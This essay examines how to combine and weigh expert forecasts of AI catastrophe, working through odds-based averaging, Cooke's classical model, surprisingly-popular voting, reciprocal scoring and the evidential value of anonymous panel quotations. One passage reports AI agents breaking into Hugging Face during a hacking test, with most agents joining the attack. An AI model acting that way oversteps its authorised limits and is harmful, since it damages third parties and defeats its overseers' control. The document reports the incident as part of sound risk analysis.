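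Let one forecaster give a catastrophe by 2030 a 10% chance and another give it 1%. If it doesn't happen, the first had given that outcome 90% and the second 99%. The evidence favours the second by

0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1

or 1.1 to 1. A reader who had considered the two equally credible should now give the second forecaster a 52% chance of having the better estimate. If the catastrophe does happen, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 10 to 1, but few people will be in the mood to update a spreadsheet.

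More questions help if they are independent. The MIT–Queensland panel put 18 risks at 10% or more. If a rival had given each of them 1% and none led to catastrophe, the evidence would favour the rival by

1.1¹⁸ = 5.6

to 1, which would raise an even split to 85%. That would be worth having. But these risks overlap, and in the extreme case where all 18 refer to the same event, the evidence is back to 1.1 to 1. Getting to 20 to 1 from one forecast every five years would take 32 forecasts in a row without a catastrophe, or 160 years.

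The dispute among the tournament's forecasters over 2030 is even harder to settle. If no AI catastrophe happens by then, the evidence will favour a forecaster who gave it a 0.01% chance over one who gave it 0.35% by about 1.003 to 1, which is practically no evidence.

The MIT–Queensland study presents two further obstacles. People may disagree about whether a catastrophe has happened, because the scale has no rule for adding up losses. The panel's estimates also depend on scenarios. If governments adopt strict rules in 2028 and nothing terrible follows, a panellist who gave 21.5% under business as usual may well be right to say that her estimate didn't apply to what happened.

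Smaller or earlier events are more informative because forecasters give them higher probabilities and some will happen. In the tournament, experts gave a 9% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while superforecasters gave 1%. If he did, the result would favour the experts by 9 to 1. Yearly cybercrime losses or the first AI-driven event with 50 deaths would add more evidence. But Rosenberg and colleagues found that people on both sides could accept such results and still disagree about 2100.

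The MIT–Queensland survey closed in November 2025, before events that might have changed some answers. In July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The attack is closer than any theoretical argument to the real demonstrations that sceptics had asked for, though it doesn't establish that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute's wave of May and June 2026 also closed before the attack.

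Saeri and colleagues suggest repeating such surveys to track how expert opinion changes as AI develops. The best people to ask again would be the 2025 panellists, with the same wording and without showing them their old answers. If those who had rated misalignment as a minor risk changed their ratings after July and those who had rated it highly didn't, the first group would have learned something new from the incident. If everyone's ratings changed by the same amount on every risk, including toxic content and environmental harm, the change would look more like a shift in mood.

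## How can judgements be combined when nobody's record is known?

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panellists are specialists in AI risk, "not forecasters with a track record of accurate predictions". Without track records, an analyst has no obvious reason to trust one panellist more than another, so giving everyone equal weight is the natural starting point. The analyst must still choose which kind of average to use, and that choice can change the result severalfold.

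### Three averages

Suppose five panellists put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%. Panels in this section are invented unless they come from a named study.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the answers and divide by five | 17.6% |
| Median | Take the middle answer | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Convert the answers to odds, multiply them, take the fifth root and convert back | 7.7% |

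The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 20% becomes 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. For this panel the combined odds are

(0.0101 × 0.0204 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 1.5)^(1/5) = 0.0835

which is a probability of 0.0835/1.0835, or 7.7%.

The mean suits a panel whose members hold rival theories, any of which could be right. It's the forecast of someone who gives each panellist a one-in-five chance of having the right theory. The 60% answer should then count for a lot, but one extreme answer can also dominate the result. If that panellist said 90% instead, the mean would rise to 23.6%.

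Taking the median means treating the middle of the panel as about right and ignoring how far away the extremes are. The panellist at 60% could say 99% without changing the median, which is good protection against exaggeration. But she also couldn't raise it if she had seen strong evidence that the others lacked.

The geometric mean of odds treats each answer as an assessment of evidence. If all five panellists learn a fact that doubles their odds, the combined odds also double, whereas the odds implied by the mean rise by only 54%. Its weakness is its sensitivity to very low answers. If the lowest answer were 0.01% instead of 1%, the result would fall from 7.7% to 3.2%, while the mean would barely change. A single answer of zero makes the result zero, whatever the other answers are. MIT–Queensland panellists could give catastrophe zero points, so an analyst using this rule would have to replace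 the zeros with a small number, and the result would depend on the number chosen.

Some evidence supports working with odds. In 2014 the statistician Ville Satopää and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and it beat several common alternatives, including the mean. Their rule also moves the result away from 50%, because each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is therefore too cautious. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5, a moderate adjustment, would turn the panel's 7.7% into 2.4%. The adjustment is justified only if the forecasters have different evidence, and not if they have all read the same papers.

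The MIT–Queensland study reports means, which are usually the highest of the three averages when a few answers are very high. Means are practical here because the mean points for the five severity levels add up to 100, while the medians usually don't. But another averaging rule could well put fewer than 18 risks above the 10% line, which anyone could check using the public ballots.

### How many independent opinions does a panel hold?

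Averaging works because people's mistakes partly cancel out, which they can't do if everyone makes the same mistake. Let a panellist's error be the gap between her estimate and the probability that the available evidence supports. If the errors of n panellists are equally large and have an average correlation of ρ with one another, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent panellists. The study's chance of catastrophe from weapons & cyberattacks came from 84 people:

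| Correlation between errors | What 84 panellists are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84 |
| 0.05 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.2, even 840 panellists would be worth about five independent ones, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ. It's more useful to recruit people who make different mistakes. If the 84 panellists consisted of two groups of 42, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group and none between them, they would be worth about nine.

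Nobody knows how correlated AI experts' errors are, and we can't work it out from their ratings of a single risk. If everyone's estimate is ten points too high, the ratings look exactly like those of a panel with no shared error. But the correlation is probably above zero, because the panellists read many of the same papers, answered the same ballot and saw the same comments between rounds. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* notes that such communication may make people's errors related.

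Even a modest correlation between experts' errors greatly widens the margin of error. The published 95% interval for weapons & cyberattacks, 15.1% to 27.5%, implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. If the correlation were 0.2, an interval that allowed for shared error would run from zero to about 50%.

### Cooke's classical model

Equal weights also waste information if some panellists are much better judges than others. Roger Cooke, whose rules on disclosure appeared earlier, developed the "classical model" to identify the better judges within a single study. Analysts have used it to study nuclear safety and volcanoes, and for the World Health Organization's estimates of disease from contaminated food.

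1. The analyst writes seed questions, whose answers she knows or soon will but the experts don't. They have to come from the experts' own field. An early study by Cooke and two colleagues found that performance on general-knowledge questions didn't predict performance on professional ones.
2. For each question, every expert gives three numbers. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the lowest, a 50% chance that it's below the middle one and a 95% chance that it's below the highest.
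3. The three numbers create four ranges. Over many questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would find 5% of the true values in the bottom range, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% in the top one. The calibration score measures how well her results fit that pattern.
4. The information score measures how narrow her ranges are. This stops an expert from doing well merely by answering "between zero and a trillion" every time.
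5. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off. She chooses the cut-off that makes the combined forecast perform best on the seed questions.
6. She uses the weights to average the experts' answers to the questions that nobody can check.

Suppose two experts, Ruth and Omar, answer ten seed questions:

| | Bottom range | Lower middle | Upper middle | Top range |
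|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of true values | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Ruth | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Omar | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Six of the ten true values fell outside the limits that Omar thought were 90% certain, so he is badly overconfident. To calculate the calibration score, the analyst takes the share s of true values in each range and the expected share p, and computes

2 × 10 × (sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four ranges)

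where ln is the natural logarithm. The result is 0.89 for Ruth and 15.0 for Omar. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least that large by bad luck, which a standard statistical table (the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom) gives as 0.83 for Ruth and 0.002 for Omar.

For the information score, let the plausible values on every question run from 0 to 100. Ruth's three numbers are always 20, 50 and 80, and Omar's are 40, 50 and 60. The score compares the probability p that an expert assigns to each range with the share r of the whole scale that the range covers:

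sum of p × ln(p/r) over the four ranges

Ruth scores 0.23 for informativeness and Omar scores 1.15, five times as much. But her calibration score is more than 400 times his, so multiplying the two scores gives her 99% of the weight. A cut-off anywhere between their calibration scores would exclude Omar and give her all of it.

Ten questions are a crude test, though. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time still has a 38% chance of missing no more than two out of ten, as Ruth did.

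### Do the weights improve the forecast?

Some experts should get less weight than others. Across 33 professional studies that used the classical model after 2006, 227 of the 320 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. If all 320 had been well calibrated, only about 16 would have scored that low. Still, 25 of the 33 studies had at least one expert who scored 0.05 or higher.

It's harder to show that the weights improve forecasts on new questions. Analysts choose the weights to fit the seed questions, so the weighted forecast does well on those. A fair test is cross-validation, in which analysts set the weights using some of the seed questions and score the forecast on the rest. In 2008 Robert Clemen held back one seed question at a time and found that the weighted forecasts had no clear advantage over equally weighted ones.

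Cooke replied that holding back single questions biases the test. If Ruth did badly on a question and Omar did well, removing it raises Ruth's weight and lowers Omar's, and the combined forecast is then scored on the question Ruth got wrong. In 2014 Justin Eggstaff and two colleagues tried every possible way to split the seed questions in a large set of studies, and performance weights did better.

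In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke analysed the 33 studies, using 80% of the seed questions to set the weights. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of them, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. This is strong evidence, but it depends on how the forecasts are scored. The performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but somewhat less well calibrated, and they won on the product of the two scores, which the classical model tries to maximise. An insurer that wants precise ranges should probably prefer performance weights, while a regulator mainly worried about surprises might reasonably keep equal ones. The evidence also comes almost entirely from people who use the method, since hardly anyone else asks professional experts seed questions.

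There is less dispute that averaging the experts' limits is a risky shortcut. If one expert's range is 10 to 20 and another's is 80 to 90, the average is 45 to 55, where neither expects the answer to be. In 18 of the 33 studies, forecasts made this way failed the calibration test at the 5% level. Averaging the probabilities, as the MIT–Queensland study did, is safer because it preserves both possibilities.

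### When an answer is more popular than expected

Seed questions don't help an analyst who has only one question and knows nothing about the people who answered it. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose asking people for their own answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer. The analyst then chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

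Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know that it's a big historic city, while a minority know that the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60 of 100 people vote yes and predict that 85% of the group will agree, while the 40 who vote no expect 70% to say yes, because they know that the mistake is common. The average prediction for yes is

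0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 70% = 79%

Yes got only 60%, so no is "surprisingly popular", and it's correct.

Weighting votes by confidence doesn't solve this problem, because people who voted yes were about as confident as people who voted no. Prelec and colleagues also prove that votes and confidence together can't always identify the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. People's predictions of how others will vote add evidence about which facts are widely known.

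They tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, trivia, dermatologists' diagnoses of skin lesions and the prices of modern artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for the capitals but only 14% for the trivia questions. On the trivia questions, people mostly predicted that answers would split almost evenly, so their predictions gave the rule little information.

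The art results are the most relevant to rare disasters. Everyone knows that few paintings sell for more than $30,000, so people who are unsure guess low. A typical art professional had a 30% chance of recognising a $100,000 work as expensive, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time, because the vote counted their shared knowledge once for each person. AI experts may also all start from the observation that catastrophes are rare, and averaging their answers would then give that observation too much weight.

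An organiser could ask AI panellists, "Given current evidence, is the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at least 10%?" and have them predict what share of the panel will say yes. If 40% say yes and the average prediction was 30%, the rule picks yes because it was more popular than predicted. However, the theory behind the rule assumes that people start from the same background knowledge and understand how others would vote if each answer were true. If worried researchers keep quiet at work, their colleagues will underestimate how many of them there are, and yes will be surprisingly popular whether or not it's right. Similarly, if 3% of people think the Moon landings were faked and the public expects 1%, the rule picks the conspiracy theory.

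The method also fails when the evidence is misleading, as Prelec and colleagues acknowledge, because it finds the answer that best fits what people know. People can also manipulate it. In the Philadelphia example, 25 people who wanted yes to win could predict that nobody would vote for it. If their honest predictions would have averaged 79%, the overall average would fall to 59%. Yes would then win because its 60% of the vote would exceed the average prediction.

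A payment scheme called the Bayesian truth serum discourages this. It rewards people for accurately predicting how others will answer, and for choosing answers that turn out to be more popular than predicted. The second reward is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the actual vote share to the predicted one. In the Philadelphia example, this is ln(40/21), or 0.64, for people who voted no and ln(60/79), or −0.28, for those who voted yes. But a panellist who cares more about AI policy than about a small payment may cheat anyway.

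### Predicting another group's answer

A different approach gives panellists a reason to think hard when nobody can grade their answers. The 2022 tournament used it for its most distant questions. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the others to look carefully for the truth does best by doing the same.

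The method can go wrong because it rewards agreement on any number. In an example from the paper, three forecasters estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century. A lazy guess is zero, a quick search suggests 100 million and serious modelling gives 500 million. If all three guess zero, none gains by working harder alone. The problem disappears if the reward is big enough and everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the work, because the others must then try to match her estimate.

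Karger and colleagues tested the method with 1,284 members of the public, who forecast ten short-term outcomes such as Covid-19 cases and oil prices. They offered some people prizes for forecasts close to the truth and others prizes for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group had no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, the two rewarded groups were equally accurate and did better than the control group. On a second measure, which used people's full ranges, the group rewarded for matching the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

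This is encouraging, but the superforecasters whom people tried to match had excellent records, and their own prizes depended on the truth. An AI panel would have no such group to match, because nobody has records like that for AI catastrophe. If two groups try only to match each other, nothing outside them keeps their answers close to reality.

A second study came nearer to that situation, and it showed that two separate groups can agree closely and still make the same large mistake. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters each predicted how 13 policies would change the number of US deaths from Covid-19. The teams didn't communicate, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order (a correlation of 0.83). Their forecasts without any new policy can be graded, and they were far too low. The median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the actual figure was just under 379,000.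 The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

The reward can also make people hide what they believe. If a forecaster cares both about the truth and about the prize, her best answer is

(a × her belief + b × the median she expects) / (a + b)

where a and b measure how much she cares about each. Suppose an AI expert believes the chance of catastrophe is 2%, expects the other group to say 20% and cares three times as much about the prize. She answers 15.5%. In the Covid-19 study, 7 of the 19 people who completed a follow-up survey admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, although they said the difference was only 15% on average.

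The same reward tempts a forecaster to ignore evidence that she thinks the other group lacks. To reduce this temptation, Karger and colleagues suggest large groups whose members share information freely. If each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding a particular article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But someone at an AI company who has seen an unpublished safety test can't count on anyone in the other group finding it, and knowledge like hers is what a panel needs most. Forecasters could also cheat by agreeing on answers with a friend in the other group, so the organisers need to keep secret who is in each group.

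In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues propose using the method for more than probabilities. Forecasters could also predict others' judgements of how insightful an explanation is, or of how much a short-term question reveals about a long-term risk. That could help organisers choose seed questions.

### What can an anonymous panel use?

The methods differ in how much organisers need to know about who gave which answer:

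| Method | What each panellist provides | What the organisers must be able to connect |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, median or geometric mean of odds | An estimate | Nothing |
| Surprisingly popular rule | A vote and a prediction of the panel's vote | Nothing, unless they pay for honesty |
| Reciprocal scoring | A prediction of the other group's median | Each answer and the person who earns the reward |
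| Classical model | Answers to seed questions and an estimate | Each person's seed answers and her estimate |

A code that lasts for one survey is enough for the classical model, but a stable pseudonym is much better because panellists need to answer many seed questions in each field. MIT–Queensland panellists rated more than eight risks on average, so ten seed questions per risk would have meant more than 80 extra questions each. A stable pseudonym would allow these to be spread over four yearly surveys, at about 20 a year.

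Organisers can't base seed questions on past AI catastrophes, because there haven't been any. For some risks, they can find reasonable substitutes. For fraud and cyberattacks, they can ask about next year's reported losses or how long companies will take to fix a newly discovered flaw. For misalignment, they can ask how often the next models will break a given rule in a published safety test. Substitutes are harder to find for power centralization. Market shares are easy to check, but they are weak evidence of whether someone could seize control of a country.

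Skill at short-term questions may not carry over to forecasting catastrophes. People who extend current trends do well on most short-term questions, but a catastrophe would break the trend. A panellist who assumes that next year will resemble this one could get an excellent score and still be the last to foresee a disaster.

The best reply is that seed questions also test whether people recognise what they don't know. If six out of ten true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges in her own field, she is probably overconfident on harder questions too. Weighting the panellists equally doesn't avoid the problem either, because it means treating them as equally good judges, which the 33 studies make hard to believe.

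The reply is a better reason to ignore the worst performers than to give nearly all the weight to the best one. If AI experts did about as well as the 320 experts in those studies, roughly 35 of the 120 who rated dangerous capabilities would have calibration scores above 0.05. Organisers could publish the average for those 35 next to the average for all 120. If the two were close, readers wouldn't need to settle whether short-term skill carries over. If the 35 averaged 8% and the whole panel 21.5%, readers would have good reason to ask the 35 what they thought the others had got wrong.

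## How far should one anonymous statement change a reader's mind?

Few readers will download the panel's ballots. They are more likely to see a single remark by an unnamed expert, in the study's supplement or a news story, and they cannot average it with other experts' judgements. One way to weigh the remark is to treat the expert as a measuring instrument that may be broken.

### A speaker who may not know

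*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) examines how far test results support a hypothesis when the instrument isn't fully reliable. In its basic model, a reliable instrument always gives the right result. An unreliable one gives a positive result with some fixed probability, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

No expert is right about AI every time, so a softer version fits better here. Suppose a competent speaker asserts a claim 80% of the time if it's true and 20% of the time if it's false, while an uninformed speaker asserts it 50% of the time either way. If c is the chance that the speaker is competent, the likelihood ratio (how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it's false) is

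(0.8c + 0.5(1 − c)) / (0.2c + 0.5(1 − c))

To update her belief, the reader multiplies her odds by this ratio. If she thought the claim 10% likely, her odds were 1 to 9. With c at 50%, the ratio is 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, so her new odds are 0.206 to 1, a probability of 17%.

| Chance that the speaker is competent | Likelihood ratio | A belief of 10% rises to |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 31% |
| 50% | 1.86 | 17% |
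| 20% | 1.27 | 12% |

If the reader thinks the speaker is half as likely to be competent, her statement raises the reader's belief by 7 points instead of 21, a reduction of about two thirds.

The statement should also change what the reader thinks of the speaker. If a claim is 10% likely, competent speakers would assert it 26% of the time and uninformed speakers 50% of the time. A reader who initially gave the speaker a 50% chance of being competent should therefore lower it to 34%. If four more unknown speakers independently make the same claim, the chance that the first speaker is competent rises to 52%.

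The 80% and 20% are generous for AI catastrophes, because nobody has shown that experts can tell true claims from false ones that well. If the figures for competent speakers are only 60% and 40%, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and even a reader who is certain that the speaker is competent should raise their probability only from 10% to 14%.

Claveau's *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* criticises Bovens and Hartmann for treating unreliable sources as random. People who are wrong about AI are often wrong in a consistent direction. Someone who sells security software might call AI attacks a severe threat 90% of the time, whatever the evidence. If the speaker is equally likely to be a competent expert or such a seller, the ratio falls from 1.86 to 1.55. If the alternative to the expert is instead an AI company employee who likes to play down the threat and would make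 the claim only 10% of the time, the ratio rises to 3. A warning is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interests, but readers of an unattributed quotation can't tell whether it does.

### What anonymity leaves to go on

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts who disagree. An unattributed quotation from the MIT–Queensland study preserves little of it:

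| Evidence about an expert | What the reader of a quotation still has |
|---|---|
| Her arguments | Whatever the excerpt contains, usually without an opponent's reply |
| Agreement from other experts | The panel's ratings, but no count of who shares this particular view |
| Credentials and other experts' opinions of her | The knowledge that she passed the study's screening questions |
| Her interests and biases | Nothing, unless she mentions them |
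| Her track record | Nothing |

Not knowing an expert's interests can matter a lot. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because laypeople can check them without becoming experts. His example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Today only a specialist can say whether it will happen, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether the specialist was right. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something others don't. Readers can't make this inference about a panellist whose earlier statements they can't identify.

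### Somebody chose the quotation

The calculations so far assume that the reader asked one speaker and heard her answer, but Saeri and colleagues picked about 120 excerpts, three to five for each risk, from a larger pool of comments. They looked for comments that reflected a pattern across several experts, offered reasoning not found in another excerpt, named something specific, and were clear and grammatical.

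Those criteria are sensible for showing how panellists think, but they don't include accuracy. In one excerpt, on lack of transparency, a panellist blames "AI technology" for Boeing's plane crashes. If the panellist meant the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, this is wrong. In both, conventional flight-control software pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor.

Selection can remove nearly all of a quotation's value as evidence. Suppose 120 people comment on a risk, and each has an 8% chance of making a certain point if it's true and a 2% chance if it's false. If the reader picked one panellist at random and heard the point, the likelihood ratio would be 4. But if the researchers print the point whenever anybody makes it, the chance that it appears is

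1 − 0.92¹²⁰ = 99.995% if it is true

1 − 0.98¹²⁰ = 91% if it is false

The ratio is now 1.1, which raises a belief of 10% only to 11%. With 34 commenters, the size of the study's smallest group, the ratio would be 1.9. Although a bigger panel makes an average more stable, any one quotation from it is less informative, because a big panel will include someone who makes almost any given claim.

Requiring each excerpt to reflect a pattern should help. If the researchers print the point only when at least three of the 120 make it, the ratio rises to 2.3. However, Saeri and colleagues don't report how many panellists made each point, and the excerpts come from the second and third rounds, so some panellists may have been repeating comments they had read. Goldman proves that a second believer adds no evidence if she is as likely to follow the first when the claim is false as when it's true.

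Readers also cannot learn the balance of opinion by counting excerpts on each side. The researchers avoided repeating the same reasoning, so a view held by fifty panellists and a view held by three could each get one excerpt.

A single hand-picked quotation is enough for some purposes. The panellist's question about losses between $10 billion and $100 billion showed that the scale had left at least one person unsure, regardless of who she was or how many others understood it. Quotations are good evidence of how panellists reasoned, even when they are almost worthless as evidence about AI.

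### Does the statement need its author?

Some arguments are equally strong whoever makes them, because readers can check them for themselves. The panellist who objected to counting lost wages as catastrophic harm also gave a smaller example: if 200 graphic designers on $50,000 a year lose a year's work to AI, the damage exceeds $1 million, the scale's threshold for substantial harm. A reader can multiply the two numbers, get $10 million and look up the threshold. The example doesn't show that 200 designers have lost their jobs, which would need separate evidence. Readers can also test the panellists' comparisons of AI with knives, or of regulators with judges, without knowing who made them.

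Other statements cite a source that anyone can open. A panellist who thought the arts and recreation sector was at very high risk from toxic content cited "evidence that Meta's AI has already initiated erotic conversations with minors" and linked to a Reuters investigation from August 2025. That investigation was mainly about internal Meta rules that had allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. The rules are alarming, but they don't show that a chatbot started such a conversation.

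The inference from Meta to the arts sector is even weaker. A chatbot made by a social media company is poor evidence about any part of that sector, which in the study includes theatres, museums, sports teams and casinos. A reader can see both problems without knowing who wrote the comment.

Readers can also use public data to check a claim, even without a link to a source. One panellist wrote that ten companies, most of them now AI companies, had roughly quadrupled their share of the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, to 38% within five years. That would put their starting share at about 9.5%, but Apple and Microsoft alone made up about 12% of the index in autumn 2020, so the increase must have been much smaller. The 38% figure could still be right, and so could the panellist's broader point that economic power is becoming more concentrated.

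The author's identity matters a little for statements like these, because an expert is more likely to know which sources contradict the one she cites. It matters far more when a speaker appeals to her own unpublished or unnamed work. One panellist, for example, cited "my research in AI fairness and safety" to support a rating on discrimination. Without her name, readers can't find that research or check which systems she tested and how, so they have to rely on the chance that an unknown speaker is competent.

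Many comments combine these elements, so readers should separate them before deciding how much to believe. The same panellist also argued that competition would push companies to get around safeguards. That argument doesn't depend on her research, so readers can find it persuasive even if they ignore her appeal to that research.

### Fluent writers and private knowledge

Judging arguments without knowing who made them rewards people who write well. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. One panellist, arguing that model developers shouldn't be responsible for security, wrote that no system is expected to secure itself and added "thx Godel!" Gödel's theorems are about what formal systems of mathematics can prove, and they don't settle who should protect a computer network. The joke may lead a reader who knows Gödel only by name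 to think the argument is deeper than it is.

The method also seems to ignore people who know things they can't explain in public. An employee who has seen an unpublished safety test may be able to say only that the results worried her. Someone who has read three newspaper articles can write a much fuller argument, although he knows less.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that an outsider who tries to settle a dispute between experts on its merits is unlikely to do well, because the experts' training gives them a significant edge.

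These objections are right about arguments with technical premises. If a panellist argues that a new training method will stop models from deceiving people, most readers can't tell whether the premises are true, and they shouldn't let good prose persuade them. But readers need no expertise to check that 200 times $50,000 is $10 million. They can judge an argument without knowing who made it if they can check every step. Otherwise, they need evidence about the speaker. To avoid being swayed by fluent writing, they can rewrite the argument as a list of plain claims and see which are still convincing.

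Private knowledge should still change a reader's mind, but how much depends on how likely the speaker is to be competent. If an independent checker confirms that the employee works on safety tests, and this raises the chance that she is competent from 50% to 90%, her statement should raise a reader's estimate from 10% to 27%, rather than to 17%. Checking who she is therefore makes her knowledge more useful to readers than a more eloquent comment would, and organisers can do this without publishing her name.

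### Five questions for any anonymous quotation

1. What does the speaker claim? Separate facts about the present from forecasts and from opinions about who ought to act.
2. How could she know? Someone may have seen part of what she describes and inferred the rest.
3. Who checked her credentials, and what did they check?
4. Who chose the quotation, from how many, and by what rule?
5. Does evidence from people with other sources and other interests agree?

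In one comment on cybercrime in the study's supplement, a panellist reports "a strong trend in red-team tests on AI projects" towards lower barriers for criminals and fraudsters. (In a red-team test, people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.) The panellist adds that criminals are building AI into tools they sell as services, and that these tools automate writing malicious code and searching for vulnerabilities.

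The claim is about the present and includes no number or forecast, so a reader can't use it to support the panel's 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks. A more precise version would be that AI has made it much easier for unskilled criminals to carry out attacks.

Someone who runs red-team tests is better placed to know what AI tools can do against real systems than what criminals buy and sell, unless she also follows criminal markets, which the comment doesn't mention. The part about the criminal trade may come from industry reports that other panellists have read too.

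Readers can judge the panellist's credentials only from her own answers to the screening questions. A 50% chance that she is competent on this specific claim seems reasonable, though another reader might choose 70%.

The comment was a response to an open question about which risks worried panellists most, so those who weren't worried about cybercrime had little reason to mention it. The comment also appears three times in the supplement, under AI security vulnerabilities, weapons & cyberattacks, and fraud & scams, so a quick reader could easily mistake it for three panellists who agree.

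The independent evidence is mixed. SaferAI's models mostly estimated more risk with AI than without it, but many of the estimates came from language models, and the lead author, Malcolm Murray, is also an author of the MIT–Queensland study and may have been on its panel. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can break into a real company, but not that an unskilled criminal could use them to do so.

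Suppose this evidence leaves a reader 60% confident that AI has made attacks much easier for unskilled criminals. If the reader had picked this panellist at random and asked for a comment, the likelihood ratio of 1.86 would raise that confidence to 74%. To allow for selection, suppose ten panellists run red-team tests, and each had a 13% chance of writing such a comment if the claim is true and a 7% chance if it's false. The chance that at least one would write it is 75% if the claim is true and 52% if it's false, which gives a ratio of 1.46 and raises the reader's confidence to 69%. A reader who mistook the three copies for three independent speakers and forgot about selection would reach 91%.

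The ten testers and their probabilities are guesses, which the researchers could replace by counting how many red-teamers on the panel had seen the same trend. If nine out of ten had, the reader could be much more confident than 69%. If only one had, her confidence should probably drop below 60%.
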